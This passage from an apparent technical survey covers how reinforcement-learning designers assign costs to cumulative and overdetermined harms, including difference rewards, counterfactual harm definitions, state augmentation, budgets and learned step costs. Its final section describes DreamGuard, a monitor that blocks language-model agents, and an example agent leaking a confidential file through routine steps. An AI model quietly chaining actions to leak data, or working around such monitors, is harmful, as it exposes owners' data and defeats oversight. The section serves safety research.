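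But if one agent performs all the acts and training adds up its scores, as it does over an episode, any rule whose scores sum to the total harm gives the right incentive, because the agent's total penalty is the same however the rule divides it. Scoring each act by its marginal contribution then penalizes the agent too much. For example, an agent that gains 12 from each act would stop at three acts instead of six. For a single learner, the sequential score is the most convenient choice, since a designer can calculate it at each step from the number of acts so far.

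Li, Lee and Bareinboim apply the Shapley value to this situation by dividing the result among the actions in one agent's trajectory. They simulate the run again with some actions redrawn from a baseline policy and measure how the total reward changes. They prove that replacing the original rewards with the resulting scores leaves the best policy unchanged. The Shapley value still fails among ten separate agents because each agent bears only its own share.

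With threshold harm, judging acts by their marginal contributions can leave separate agents stuck in a bad outcome. Suppose ten agents each perform an act worth 9. Together the acts bring a gain of 90 and do 100 units of harm, while four acts would bring 36 and do none. Each agent's marginal contribution to the harm is zero, so none has a reason to stop. The Shapley value instead assigns each agent 10 units of the harm, so each would rather quit, and the share assigned to those who remain keeps rising until only four are left. But if each act is worth 12, a share of 10 deters nobody. All ten agents continue for a net gain of 20, although four acts would have brought 48.

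### Difference rewards

Designers who train many agents together face the same choice of rule. The simplest method is to give every agent the whole group's reward. In 1999 the computer scientists Wolpert and Tumer proposed giving each agent its marginal contribution instead, now usually called a *difference reward*:

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z without i).

Here z is what all the agents do, and G is the group's reward. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* called a version of this the "wonderful life utility", because it compares the world with one in which the agent "had never existed".

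The agent cannot affect the subtracted term, so any change in its behaviour changes Dᵢ and G by the same amount. If one of ten agents stops adding to the rising harm, the group's reward rises from −100 to −81 and the agent's rises from −19 to 0, an improvement of 19 in each case. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* gives the general form, in which designers may subtract any quantity that does not depend on the agent's move.

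A shared reward is aligned with the group too, but other agents' behaviour makes it hard to learn from. Suppose eight agents are acting, then one stops and two others start. The harm rises from 64 to 81, so the shared reward falls even for the agent that stopped, while that agent's difference reward correctly rises from −15 to 0. According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, this clearer signal is the main advantage of difference rewards. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) adds that a shared reward in a large data network would require telling every router the throughput of the entire network at each step.

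The method fails when a harm is *overdetermined*, meaning that it has more than enough causes to bring it about. If ten agents act and five would have been enough, every difference reward is zero, and the rewards stay zero if up to four agents stop. If exactly five act, each gets −100, a total of −500 for 100 units of harm. Alignment still holds throughout, even when the rewards are zero, because no agent could then have improved the outcome by stopping alone. But alignment ensures only that no agent gains by making things worse for the group, so the group can remain in a bad state that no agent can end alone.

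Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, tested difference rewards on eight simulated firefighting units (four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft). Each unit's reward is the burning it prevented, which the simulator measures by replaying a step without that unit's water or firebreak, using the same random draws for how the fire spreads. Moghaddasi changed only the reward between teams and scored each team by how long the map's cells burned in thirty new fires, so lower scores are better. The typical score over eight training runs was 26.6 percent with a shared reward and 20.9 percent with difference rewards, which did better in all eight matched pairs. A simpler reward for treating cells on or next to the fire scored 24.7 percent.

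Two crews that give the same cell the same treatment both get no credit, even if the cell would have burned if neither had treated it. This does little harm when the work is useful, because it encourages one of the crews to go elsewhere. But ten polluters who each score zero have no such reason to change. The replay also covers only one step, so a crew that builds a firebreak gets no credit for fire it blocks later. Moghaddasi suggests replaying several steps to capture that effect.

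A common alternative to replay, which requires a simulator, is to train a *critic*, a model that predicts the group's reward for each action. In Moghaddasi's study, critics explained more than 90 percent of the variation in the total reward, but the credit they assigned to single actions was 9 to 42 times too large. Teams trained on this credit did no better than teams trained on a shared reward. A model's accuracy in predicting a total harm is therefore weak evidence that it can divide that harm among single acts.

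Moghaddasi also describes D++, a method for tasks that succeed only if several agents act together. It adds imaginary copies of an agent and measures how the result changes. The equivalent for an overdetermined harm would be to remove several agents at once. Removing any six of the ten acts eliminates the harm, but designers would then have to divide the 100 units among the six.

### Credit in teams of language models

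Teams of language models communicate in text, so researchers can often replay their work without a special simulator. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) replace one message in the record with an alternative and let the rest of the team finish again from that point. They credit the original message with the resulting change in the final score.

For a team of two, Chen and colleagues ranked the messages using four such continuations per alternative, and the ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with a more thorough reference. The correlation was 0.29 for a critic trained on the same data. They then used the credit to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, in both roles. The team solved 82.8 percent of the problems in MATH500, a standard mathematics test, compared with 74.5 percent when every message in a run received the same score.

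The method worked much less well when a message had little influence. Chen and colleagues checked whether two halves of the continuations ranked the opening messages alike. The correlation was 0.64 in the two-agent chain and 0.01 in a chain of ten. In the longer chain, the noise was roughly twice as large, but the true differences between messages were only about a twenty-fifth as large. By their formula, reducing the noise to the size of those differences would take about 65 continuations per alternative instead of four. Harms made of many tiny contributions present the same difficulty.

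Replay is also exact only if the record contains everything that affects what happens next. This is true of a mathematics problem but not of a conversation that has changed a real person, because nobody can return that person to an earlier state.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a difference reward directly. One model, the Thinker, writes out its reasoning, and another, the Solver, gives the answer. The Thinker's credit is the team's result minus the Solver's result when working alone, so the Thinker gets nothing if the Solver would have succeeded anyway. Compared with a shared reward, this raised accuracy on MATH500 by 1 to 2.2 percentage points for four models. On AMC23, a smaller test, one model gained 10 points and another lost 12.5, so the evidence for a general benefit is weak. Chen and colleagues also object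 that removing an agent measures the value of its presence, not of the message it chose. This shifts the credit for all the agent's possible messages by the same amount, which preserves their ranking but distorts comparisons between agents.

Other researchers approximate Shapley values or leave the division to a language model. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes SHARP, which samples some of the possible groups of agents instead of trying all of them. In another method, LLM-MCA, a language model reads the full record and judges what each agent contributed. The model can give an answer even for an overdetermined harm, but that answer must follow some rule of division, even if no one has stated it.

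### Definitions of harm by a single act

Another approach starts from the meaning of "harm". On the most widely accepted philosophical account, an act harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. In simplified notation, the harm done by action a with outcome y, compared with a default action d, is

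h = Σ P(y* | a, y) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y)).

U is the person's well-being, y* is an outcome that might have followed from the default action, and P is its probability given what actually happened. The sum covers all such outcomes, and the maximum prevents cases where the act helped from offsetting cases where it hurt.

The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, while a second cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Both save 80 percent. Compared with no treatment, the first harms nobody, but the second harms 10 percent of patients, since half of those it kills would have recovered untreated. An agent that looked only at survival rates would miss this difference.

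If the default for each of the ten acts is not acting, and the other nine acts are held fixed, the formula gives the act's marginal contribution, which is 19 for rising harm and 0 for threshold harm. Richens and colleagues make an agent cautious by subtracting a multiple of the harm from its objective. This has no effect when the harm is overdetermined, because the harm being multiplied is zero. An agent unsure how many others will act can still expect to do some harm, as in Kagan's argument.

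Comparisons of this kind also fail in cases of *pre-emption*, in which one cause takes effect before another that would have produced the same result. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, discuss a case in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him. He would have died anyway, so by the simple comparison the heart attack did him no harm. They therefore use a definition of causation with three conditions:

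1. The act and the outcome both occurred.
2. A different act would have led to a different outcome, if necessary with some other facts held as they actually were.
3. No smaller part of the supposed cause would meet these conditions by itself.

The cannonball did not in fact kill Batman. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death. To count as harm, the outcome must also be worse than the alternative outcome and worse than a default level of well-being. The default depends on the situation. For example, failing to tip a waiter may be a harm in the United States but not in countries where nobody expects a tip.

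Now suppose the ten acts in the threshold case happen at the same moment. No single act is a cause, because the other nine actually occurred, and the harm still happens if they are held fixed. Any six acts together are a cause, since only four would remain without them, and condition 3 rules out larger sets. Such a group closely matches Parfit's smallest group that could have prevented the harm. But there are 210 such groups, each act belongs to 126 of them, and the definition gives no way to divide a group's harm among its members.

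The verdict changes if the acts happen one after another and the lake tips at the fifth. If any of the first five had been missing, the sixth would have tipped the lake instead, so this is pre-emption. Treating it like Batman's death means holding fixed that the lake did not tip at the sixth act or later. Only the first five acts are then causes. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines the amount of harm as how far the actual outcome falls below the default or the alternative, whichever is lower. If the default is a clear lake, each of the first five acts does 100 units of harm, and the scores add up to 500. Unlike the simple comparison, this definition counts the early contributors as having done harm, but its scores do not divide the total among them.

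Richens and colleagues handle pre-emption with a version of their formula that counts only the effects passing along chosen causal paths. Beckers and colleagues object that a modeller can tailor the result by choosing the paths. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) argues in turn, in an appendix, that the causal definition is too permissive, because an act can cause a bad outcome without being harmful. In the example of the two treatments, Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with every alternative and find that the milder one harms 16 percent of patients, who die but would have survived with the other treatment, while the stronger one harms 20 percent.

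*Quantifying Harm* also proposes adjusting probabilities to match how people react to risk, which can leave a diffuse harm uncounted. In its example, a driverless car has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash per trip at the speed limit, and half that chance at 80 percent of the limit. Most people prefer the faster car, and Beckers and colleagues reproduce this preference by treating the extra risk as zero. Over ten million trips, the faster cars would be expected to cause five more fatal crashes, yet the score for the extra risk would be zero on every trip.

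## Which harms a per-step cost can express, and what adding memory changes

With rising harm, the sequential rule gives the first act a score of 1 and the tenth a score of 19. To assign those scores, a designer has to know how many acts came before, but a standard cost function receives only the current state and action. A cost that depends only on the current transition is a *Markov cost*. It is a Markov reward with the sign reversed, so theorems about what Markov rewards can express also hold for Markov costs.

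### A task that no Markov reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who will maximize whatever reward Alice sets. Alice may think of the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. For each of these, the paper proves that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

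Their main counterexample has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action exactly once. Suppose a nursing robot has to give a patient medicines A and B, one in the morning and the other in the evening. Either order is safe, but two doses of the same medicine are harmful. The robot's state is only the time of day, so a Markov cost assigns one number to each of the four combinations of time and medicine.

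| | Medicine A | Medicine B |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | w | x |
| Evening | y | z |

The safe days cost w + z (A, then B) and x + y (B, then A). The harmful days cost w + y (A twice) and x + z (B twice). Each pair adds up to w + x + y + z, so the two safe days cannot both have a lower cost than the two harmful ones. Discounting the evening doesn't help, because it reduces y and z by the same factor in both sums.

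The designer could settle for one of the safe orders by assigning a cost of 0 to A in the morning and B in the evening, and 1 to anything else. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, confirm that a Markov reward can make any single policy optimal if that policy is deterministic and depends only on the state. But under these costs the harmless order B, A costs 2, while either double dose costs 1. If the robot gives B in the morning by mistake, its lowest-cost choice that evening is B again. Skalse and Abate argue that a reward should rank all policies correctly, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best one.

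Abel and colleagues also estimated how common such tasks are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small artificial environments, typically with four states and three actions. They found some inexpressible sets under nearly all the conditions they tried, and the share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random tasks in tiny environments are weak evidence of how often real harms have this structure, but they do show that the counterexample is not an isolated case. Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient test, based on linear programming, that takes a complete description of a small environment and either finds a suitable reward or establishes that there is none. Even when two environments each have a suitable reward, there may be no single reward that suits both.

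### Aversion to risk and the ability to go back

Suppose one policy always does 5 units of harm, and another does either 0 or 10 with equal probability. Both average 5, but a cautious designer might square the total before averaging, which gives 25 for the steady policy and 50 for the gamble. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov cost can reproduce these squared totals. If two Markov rewards rank every conceivable trajectory in the same order, their totals differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant. Squaring the harm keeps the order but changes the totals in a different way. The proof assumes a discount factor of at least 0.5, which covers almost all practical uses.

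In the gamble, whether one more risk is acceptable depends on how much harm the agent has already done, but the cost function does not receive that information. The same problem arises when harm grows as the square of the number of acts.

Skalse and Abate mention an exception for environments shaped like a tree, where only one path leads to each state. A designer can transform the totals in any way there, because each state is already a complete record of the past.

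Skalse and Abate also describe *modal* tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. One example is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting state, whether or not it ever does. Many environmental rules have this form, such as never pushing a lake past the point of recovery. They prove that for any single known environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies just as the modal task does. In the model lake, a cost on every phosphorus level above 0.5 would do this. But no single reward works in all environments, unless the task never depended on what was possible. If the lake lost 30 percent of its phosphorus a year instead of 40, the point of no return would be 0.33, and the old cost would start only after the lake had passed it. A record of the lake's past would not by itself correct this, because the designer does not know how the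 lake works.

### Putting the past into the state

Splitting the nursing robot's state "evening" into two states, "evening after A" and "evening after B", fixes the problem. A cost of 1 for repeating the morning's medicine then separates the safe days from the harmful ones. Engineers call this fix *state augmentation*.

It works for every harm that is a function of the trajectory. Let hₜ be the record of everything that has happened before step t, and let H(hₜ) be the harm done so far, starting from zero. Once the record is part of the state, the designer can set the cost of step t to

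cₜ = H(hₜ₊₁) − H(hₜ).

Each term cancels part of the next, so the costs of a whole run add up to its total harm. If the harm has no meaning halfway through a run, the designer can set the cost to zero at every step before the last and to the total harm at the last step. Either way, someone has to write H down or learn it from people's judgements of whole runs.

Often the state only needs to include a summary of the record. If the harm is f(X), where X is a running total, we can add X to the state and give a step that adds x a cost of f(X + x) − f(X). This is still a per-step cost, but it now depends on the total so far. In the case of rising harm, where n acts do n² harm, the act that follows n others has a cost of (n + 1)² − n² = 2n + 1, which gives the sequential scores 1, 3, 5 and so on.

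Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, study how far one running total can go. They call it the agent's *stock* and update it by the rule

new stock = (old stock + reward) / γ,

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1 this is a plain sum. Otherwise, the division keeps past rewards on the same scale as future ones, which the agent discounts from the present moment. For many objectives that involve risk, limits or staying near a target, no policy based on the original state alone is optimal. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that a policy based on the state and the stock can be optimal for many of them. They also trained a single agent to play the video game Pong and finish with whichever score they asked for, within a range, by changing the stock it started with.

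One drawback of adding memory is that there can be far more cases to distinguish. The number of possible histories doubles with each choice between two actions, so thirty choices produce more than a billion histories, while a count of how often one action was taken has only 31 possible values. Abel and colleagues left history-based rewards out of their study partly because the number of histories grows so quickly that learning from them may be unrealistic.

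The designer must also know what to record. A count of doses would be useless to the nursing robot because it gives two doses on both safe and harmful days. A farm's total use of fertilizer is a poor guide to the model lake's condition because the lake loses 40 percent of its phosphorus every year and also receives phosphorus from other farms.

*Reward machines* fall between a single total and a full history. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares them with 16 other ways of specifying an objective. A reward machine has a small set of internal states, such as "has read the credentials" and "has not", and the reward for a transition depends on the machine's current state. The email example in *SafetyDrift* needed this memory.

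Subramani and colleagues also prove that any function of a trajectory is a function of one discounted total, if the designer may choose the rewards freely. The proof works by giving every trajectory a different total. For example, with a discount factor of 0.1, a reward of 1 for A and a reward of 2 for B, the sequence A, B, A yields 1 + 0.2 + 0.01 = 1.21, and the digits 1, 2, 1 identify the sequence. This result makes totals look more powerful than they are, because such a total encodes the full history and so saves nothing over storing that history directly.

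### Budgets and Lagrange multipliers

Safety researchers mostly use running costs to enforce a limit. They call the usual set-up, with its limit d on the expected total cost, a *constrained Markov decision process*, and they call d the *budget*. If R(τ) and C(τ) are the total reward and total cost of a trajectory, the designer's problem is to

maximize E[R(τ)] subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ d,

where E is the average over the trajectories that the policy produces. Most algorithms replace the limit with a price, the *Lagrange multiplier* λ, and solve

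min over λ ≥ 0, max over policies, of E[R(τ)] − λ(E[C(τ)] − d).

For a fixed λ, the agent receives r − λc at each step. Training raises λ while the average cost is over budget and lowers it while the average is under. The penalty in Zhang and Guo's method has this form, with the predicted risk as the cost. The multiplier λ depends on a limit that somebody chose, so it need not equal the shadow price of a pollutant, which is the future harm that one more unit would cause.

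A fixed λ cannot fully replace the limit. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can rank policies in the same way as a combination of several rewards only if that combination is equivalent to a weighted sum. Except in trivial cases, the rule "first meet the limit, then maximize reward" is not equivalent to a weighted sum, because in a weighted sum enough extra reward can always outweigh a breach.

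Mhamed and Gu (2023), in *SCPO*, give a small example of what goes wrong without memory. It has two states, two actions, ten steps and a budget of five. Each step in the first state costs 1, and the agent should stay there for five steps and then move to the other state, where it is safe. To put numbers on this, suppose that each step in the costly state also earns a reward of 1, that the agent starts there, and that it can't come back once it has left. (If it could, it might alternate between the states and spend exactly five steps in each without counting anything.)

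The agent's state includes its location but not how long it has been there, so a deterministic policy must make the same choice every time. It either always stays, at a cost of 10, or leaves after the first step and earns only 1. A Lagrange multiplier does not help, because each step in the costly state is worth 1 − λ. The agent stays for the whole episode if λ is below 1, leaves at once if λ is above 1, and has no preference if λ equals 1, so no value of λ makes five steps better than both four and six.

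The agent could instead leave at random, with a probability of about 17 percent after each step. It would then spend an average of five steps in the costly state and earn an average reward of 5. By the definition above, this policy meets the budget and is as good as any other. Yet about 40 percent of its runs go over budget, and 19 percent reach the full cost of 10. Mhamed and Gu define their budget as an average, but their example makes sense only if the limit applies to every run. Under that stricter reading, the best policy without memory leaves after one step.

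When the state includes the running cost, the obvious solution is to stay while that cost is below 5 and then leave. Every run then earns a reward of 5 at a cost of 5. Mhamed and Gu report that tracking the running cost increases the number of states from 2 to 20. They reduce this increase by treating all totals above the budget alike, since the agent's behaviour need not change further once the budget is used up.

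Another experiment used a simulated ball that earned reward for speed and incurred a cost of 1 whenever it exceeded a speed limit. With a running total of its costs included in its state, the ball learned faster, and it accelerated and then held a constant speed. Without that total, it accelerated and later slowed down, as if to hedge. Both versions ended up earning similar rewards, so in this task memory improved learning speed more than final reward.

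### Keeping the remaining budget in the state

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) turns the same idea into a general method. The state includes the remaining budget, which starts at d and falls by the cost of each step. The agent faces its ordinary task unless the budget becomes negative, after which every step carries a very large penalty. Since costs are never negative, the budget can never increase, so the agent has to plan ahead to avoid exceeding it. With an infinite penalty, any policy whose expected penalty is finite must stay within budget with probability one. The method changes only the environment, so designers can combine it with almost any learning algorithm.

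On a task in which a robot swings a pendulum upright, Sootla and colleagues added the remaining budget to three standard algorithms, and none of the resulting policies exceeded it in testing. Versions that used a Lagrange multiplier exceeded it in some runs. On a harder task with a double pendulum, the multiplier methods learned to favour the task from some starting positions and safety from others. Their average cost was within the limit, but the cost of single runs varied widely, even though nothing in the environment was random.

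Sootla and colleagues then kept the large penalty but removed the remaining budget from the state. On the double pendulum, the agent became too cautious, left much of the budget unused and did the task badly. On the single pendulum, this made little difference, because every run started from nearly the same position and had used about the same amount of budget by any given moment. A designer who tested only the easier task could conclude that memory was unnecessary.

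The guarantee is weaker in practice because the penalty must be finite. In a more complicated navigation task, a few runs went over budget, and the agent performed worse on average than with a multiplier. The method adds one number to the state for each limit, which can slow learning, and it does not prevent violations during training. *Sauté RL* covers one limit at a time. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) extends the approach to agents that run indefinitely and are judged by averages.

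A budget that resets each episode suits only harms that don't persist into the next. Phosphorus stays in the lake between seasons, so the farm software's state would have to carry the lake's phosphorus level from one season to the next.

### What a sum of costs leaves out

Keeping a running cost in the state helps only if the total measures the harm well. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that a summed cost treats a few severe events like many mild ones. They compare two runs in which an agent tries to approach the centre of a circle without entering a forbidden zone. The total costs are similar, but the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps is eight in one run and three in the other. They propose comparing algorithms by this longest stretch, divided by the length of the run, because they regard long violations as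 more harmful than occasional ones.

The objection covers two different faults. If one large spill is worse than ten small ones with the same total volume, the designer has set the cost of the large spill too low and can raise it without adding memory. If the harm depends on how long a condition lasts without a break, adjusting the costs alone won't help. Vaccines, for example, may survive eight separate hours of warmth but not eight in a row. The state then needs to include the length of the current warm stretch and the length of the longest so far. With these, a cost of 1 at each step where the current stretch exceeds the previous longest adds up to the length of the longest stretch.

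Long stretches are not always worse, though. A hospital patient would rather have one eight-minute disturbance during the night than eight one-minute disturbances. The designer must know which pattern causes the harm before choosing what to count.

### Privacy accounting, where adding up works

Loss of privacy is a diffuse harm for which people do keep a reliable running total. Suppose a hospital answers statistical questions about its patients. One average reveals almost nothing about any single patient, but someone who asks enough overlapping questions can work out an individual record. *Differential privacy* limits this by adding random noise to every answer. A method of answering satisfies it at level ε if, for any two databases that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible answers,

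P(answer in S, with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(answer in S, without it),

and the same holds with the two databases exchanged. At ε = 0.1, one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.105.

Under *basic composition*, the levels add up, so 100 queries at ε = 0.1 cost 100 × 0.1 = 10. That is a weak guarantee, since e¹⁰ is about 22,000. *Advanced composition* provides a tighter bound in exchange for a small allowance δ for cases in which the guarantee may fail. For k queries, the total is

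ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

With k = 100 and δ = 0.00001, the first term is 4.80 and the second is 1.05, for a total of about 5.9, which corresponds to a factor of about 350. The main term grows with the square root of the number of queries because the random leaks in many noisy answers partly cancel.

Basic composition is a Markov cost, because each query adds 0.1 regardless of earlier queries. Advanced composition needs the number of queries so far in the state, because the amount each query adds depends on it. By its formula, the first query adds 0.49 and the hundredth only about 0.035. Basic composition gives the lower total for fewer than 29 queries.

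The accounting works because the hospital knows how much each query adds to a proven bound before answering it. That amount depends on the noise, which the hospital controls, and the bound holds whatever the earlier answers were and however the next query was chosen. The hospital can therefore refuse a query that would exceed the budget, without waiting for a patient's secret to leak and then working out which query caused it. The total is an upper limit on the harm, and the actual leak may be far smaller.

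Few other harms come with such a theorem. The harm that one load of fertilizer adds, for example, depends on the other loads. Even for privacy, the ledger must cover everyone who queries the same records. If two departments each spend a budget of 10, basic composition gives a bound of 20 on the total privacy loss to a person who sees both sets of answers.

### Harms that belong to the whole policy

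Some harms remain out of reach even with a perfect record of the run. Suppose many people ask an AI model which of two bridges to take out of a city, and each conversation is one trajectory. Either answer is fine for any one person, but if everyone gets the same answer, that bridge jams. Let p be the probability that the model recommends bridge A. A simple measure of concentration is

K = p² + (1 − p)²,

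which is the probability that two people get the same advice. It is 1 if the model always recommends A, 1 if it always recommends B, and 0.5 for an even mix.

Now suppose that a designer gives every conversation a cost, h(A) or h(B), depending on the advice. The policy's expected cost is

p·h(A) + (1 − p)·h(B).

For the cost to match the concentration of the two extreme policies, h(A) and h(B) must both be 1, but then an even mix also has a cost of 1. For any values of h(A) and h(B), the cost of the even mix is the average of the extremes' costs, so it can never be lower than both. A longer memory makes no difference, because the record of a conversation already contains everything that happened in it, and more memory would not add what the model would have told somebody else.

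Subramani and colleagues prove a similar result for a goal with a threshold. Suppose a designer wants a certain trajectory to occur at least half the time and doesn't care how often it occurs beyond that. Any score that favours this trajectory also rewards the agent for raising its probability from 50 percent to 100 percent, so the goal can't be expressed as an expected score over trajectories.

Such goals face a principled objection. As Subramani and colleagues explain, a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern shows that preferences over a finite set of trajectories and their probabilities fit an expected score exactly when they satisfy four axioms of rationality. Anyone who prefers the even mix to both extremes must therefore violate an axiom, and Subramani and colleagues leave open whether reasonable goals ever do. For the bridges, the answer depends on what counts as an outcome, because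 one conversation does not describe a jam that affects the whole city. If a single trajectory covered everyone's conversations, the jam would be a function of that trajectory, and the preference would break no axiom. The designer would then have one trajectory per evacuation and would again have to divide its cost among thousands of answers.

Computer scientists who verify software make a similar distinction. A *property* is a set of permitted runs, so a single run is enough to tell whether it satisfies the property. A *hyperproperty* is a set of permitted sets of runs, so checking it means looking at several runs together. The standard example is secrecy. To test whether a program leaks a password, one can run it twice with different passwords and compare what an outsider would see, since either run could look harmless alone. In the bridges example, the designer can likewise draw two independent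 conversations and assign a cost of 1 whenever the advice matches, which makes the average cost exactly K. A cost on pairs of trajectories can therefore express K, although no cost on single trajectories can.

*Reinforcement learning with general utilities* approaches the problem through the policy's *occupancy measure*, λ(s, a), which is the share of its time that the policy spends taking action a in state s, usually with later steps discounted. (This λ is unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier.) As *Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2023) explains, ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the objective is a weighted sum,

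Σ r(s, a) λ(s, a),

with the rewards as fixed weights. A general utility may be any function F of the occupancy measure, including a curved one such as K. Subramani and colleagues prove that functions of a slightly more detailed occupancy measure, which also includes the next state, can express exactly as much as functions of the policy's whole distribution of trajectories. Their proof covers finite environments and policies that depend only on the current state.

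The agent can still learn from a cost on each action, but the designer must recompute the cost as the policy changes. The right cost for an action is the rate at which F changes when the policy takes that action slightly more often. For K, recommending A costs 2p and recommending B costs 2(1 − p). If the model recommends A 80 percent of the time, A costs 1.6 and B costs 0.4, so training shifts the advice towards B. At an even split, both cost 1 and training no longer favours either. If the designer kept the original costs, training would continue to favour B until the model always recommended it, and K would return to 1.

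This flexibility undermines many of the usual methods. *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2020) points out that the value function is not well defined here, because how good a state is depends on what the policy does everywhere else. Methods that improve the policy directly can still be used, but they need an estimate of the occupancy measure. Most earlier work estimated it by counting visits, which fails when there are too many states to visit. *On the Global Optimality of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) instead trains a model to estimate it, with an error bound that depends on the number of model parameters, not the number of states. The designer must also choose F, and an agent trained to lower K could still send everyone from one neighbourhood to the same bridge. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets up the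 problem with a family of utility functions instead of a single F.

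## Learning step scores from judgements of whole trajectories

Turning the harm of a whole run into step costs requires a formula for that harm, and for many harms nobody can write one. People can often judge a finished run unsafe without knowing which step made it so. Some researchers try to infer step scores from these judgements. Others ask human or automatic annotators to identify the harmful step directly.

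### Step scores from a verdict on the run

Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, start with a large set of runs, each labelled safe or unsafe. A run counts as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe stretch, whatever happens before or after. They train a recurrent neural network, which reads a run one step at a time and carries forward a *hidden state*, a list of numbers summarizing what it has read so far. At each step t the network uses the current state, the action and the hidden state to estimate the probability pₜ that this step is safe. The probability that the whole run is safe is the product of these numbers, so its logarithm is a sum:

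log P(run is safe) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ.

Training adjusts the network until its predictions for whole runs match the labels, and −log pₜ can serve as the penalty for step t. Suppose the network gives the four steps of a run probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.10 and 0.97 of being safe. Multiplying these gives the run a 9 percent chance of being safe. The penalties are 0.01, 0.02, 2.30 and 0.03, so the third step accounts for nearly all of the total.

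A judgement of the whole run does not determine this division, because the total is the same whether the 0.10 belongs to the first step or the last. Low and Kumar narrow the possibilities by also labelling shorter stretches of the same runs. If the first two steps are safe by themselves, the blame must belong to later steps. When every opening stretch has a label, a step's score is the amount by which it lowers the log-probability that the run has been safe so far. This is a learned version of the sequential score, which suits a single learner.

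Low and Kumar tried the method on nine simulated control tasks, all with limits that depend on the recent past. In three tasks, a walking or hopping robot had to keep its average speed, in some cases only in one direction, below a threshold. For the two-legged walker, the average covered the last 50 steps. In four tasks, a ball or a car could spend at most three of the last 20 steps outside a safe zone, and in two of these it also had to obey a speed limit. The navigation task allowed one step in a dangerous area per run, and the air-conditioning task required that a server room not be too hot for two steps in a row.

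For each task, Low and Kumar collected about 400,000 runs from an agent that was learning without a safety constraint. A short program labelled the runs by applying the safety rule, but neither the network nor the agent trained later had access to this rule. The network classified runs correctly 97 to 99 percent of the time. Low and Kumar then trained a new agent to maximize reward while keeping at least 90 percent of its runs safe, using a Lagrange multiplier on the learned costs. On the simulated robots and vehicles, this agent learned to behave safely and still earned good rewards, while an unconstrained agent earned more but broke the rules.

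One variant of the agent learned from the same costs but could not see the hidden state. It did worse with the walker, the hopper and the car driving in circles, but reasonably well on most tasks, probably because the current state often gives a hint of the recent past. Another variant set its multiplier by the average probability that a run was safe, and it missed the 90 percent target on all seven robot and vehicle tasks. The main method averages the logarithms of these probabilities instead, which is stricter. If nine runs are certainly safe and the tenth has a 0.001 chance of being safe, the plain average is just over 0.90, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.50.

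These experiments show that a network can learn a running total without being told about it, at least when the total covers a short window and the labels contain no mistakes. Human verdicts would be noisier and far more expensive. At ten seconds a run, labelling 400,000 runs would take about 1,100 hours. The costs also can't be negative, because a probability can't exceed 1, so an agent that repairs earlier damage gets no credit for it. Withholding credit makes sense when a lake is past recovery, but not when a clean-up could still save it.

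### How DreamGuard judges the next action

Low and Kumar use their scores to train an agent. The monitors published in 2026 for language-model agents instead watch an agent at work and decide before each action whether to allow it. Some also keep a learned summary of the run. They add labels for individual steps, forecasts of what will happen next, and rules about when to intervene.

*DreamGuard* illustrates the need for memory with an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and later creates a public link. Each step is routine, but together they publish a confidential document. The monitor keeps a *recurrent risk state*, a fixed-size summary that it updates after every step, so it doesn't have to reread a growing history. When the agent proposes an action, the monitor predicts how the summary would change. From that prediction it calculates one score for whether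 the action would cause immediate harm and another for whether the run is heading towards harm. It smooths the second score over recent steps, combines it with the first, and then allows the action, blocks it or pauses the run. The thresholds for these decisions are set from safe runs to limit false alarms.

Training requires a label for every step. Annotators mark the *first hazard step*, the earliest action that would cause a concrete harm if the agent carried it out, which in the example is the creation of the link. Earlier steps get labels that decay with their distance from it. A step k places before the first hazard step has the label

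exp(−(k − 1)/1.5) for k = 1, 2 or 3, and 0 for larger k.

| Steps before the first hazard step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0 |

These labels measure how close a step is to the hazard. They don't measure how much the step contributed to it.

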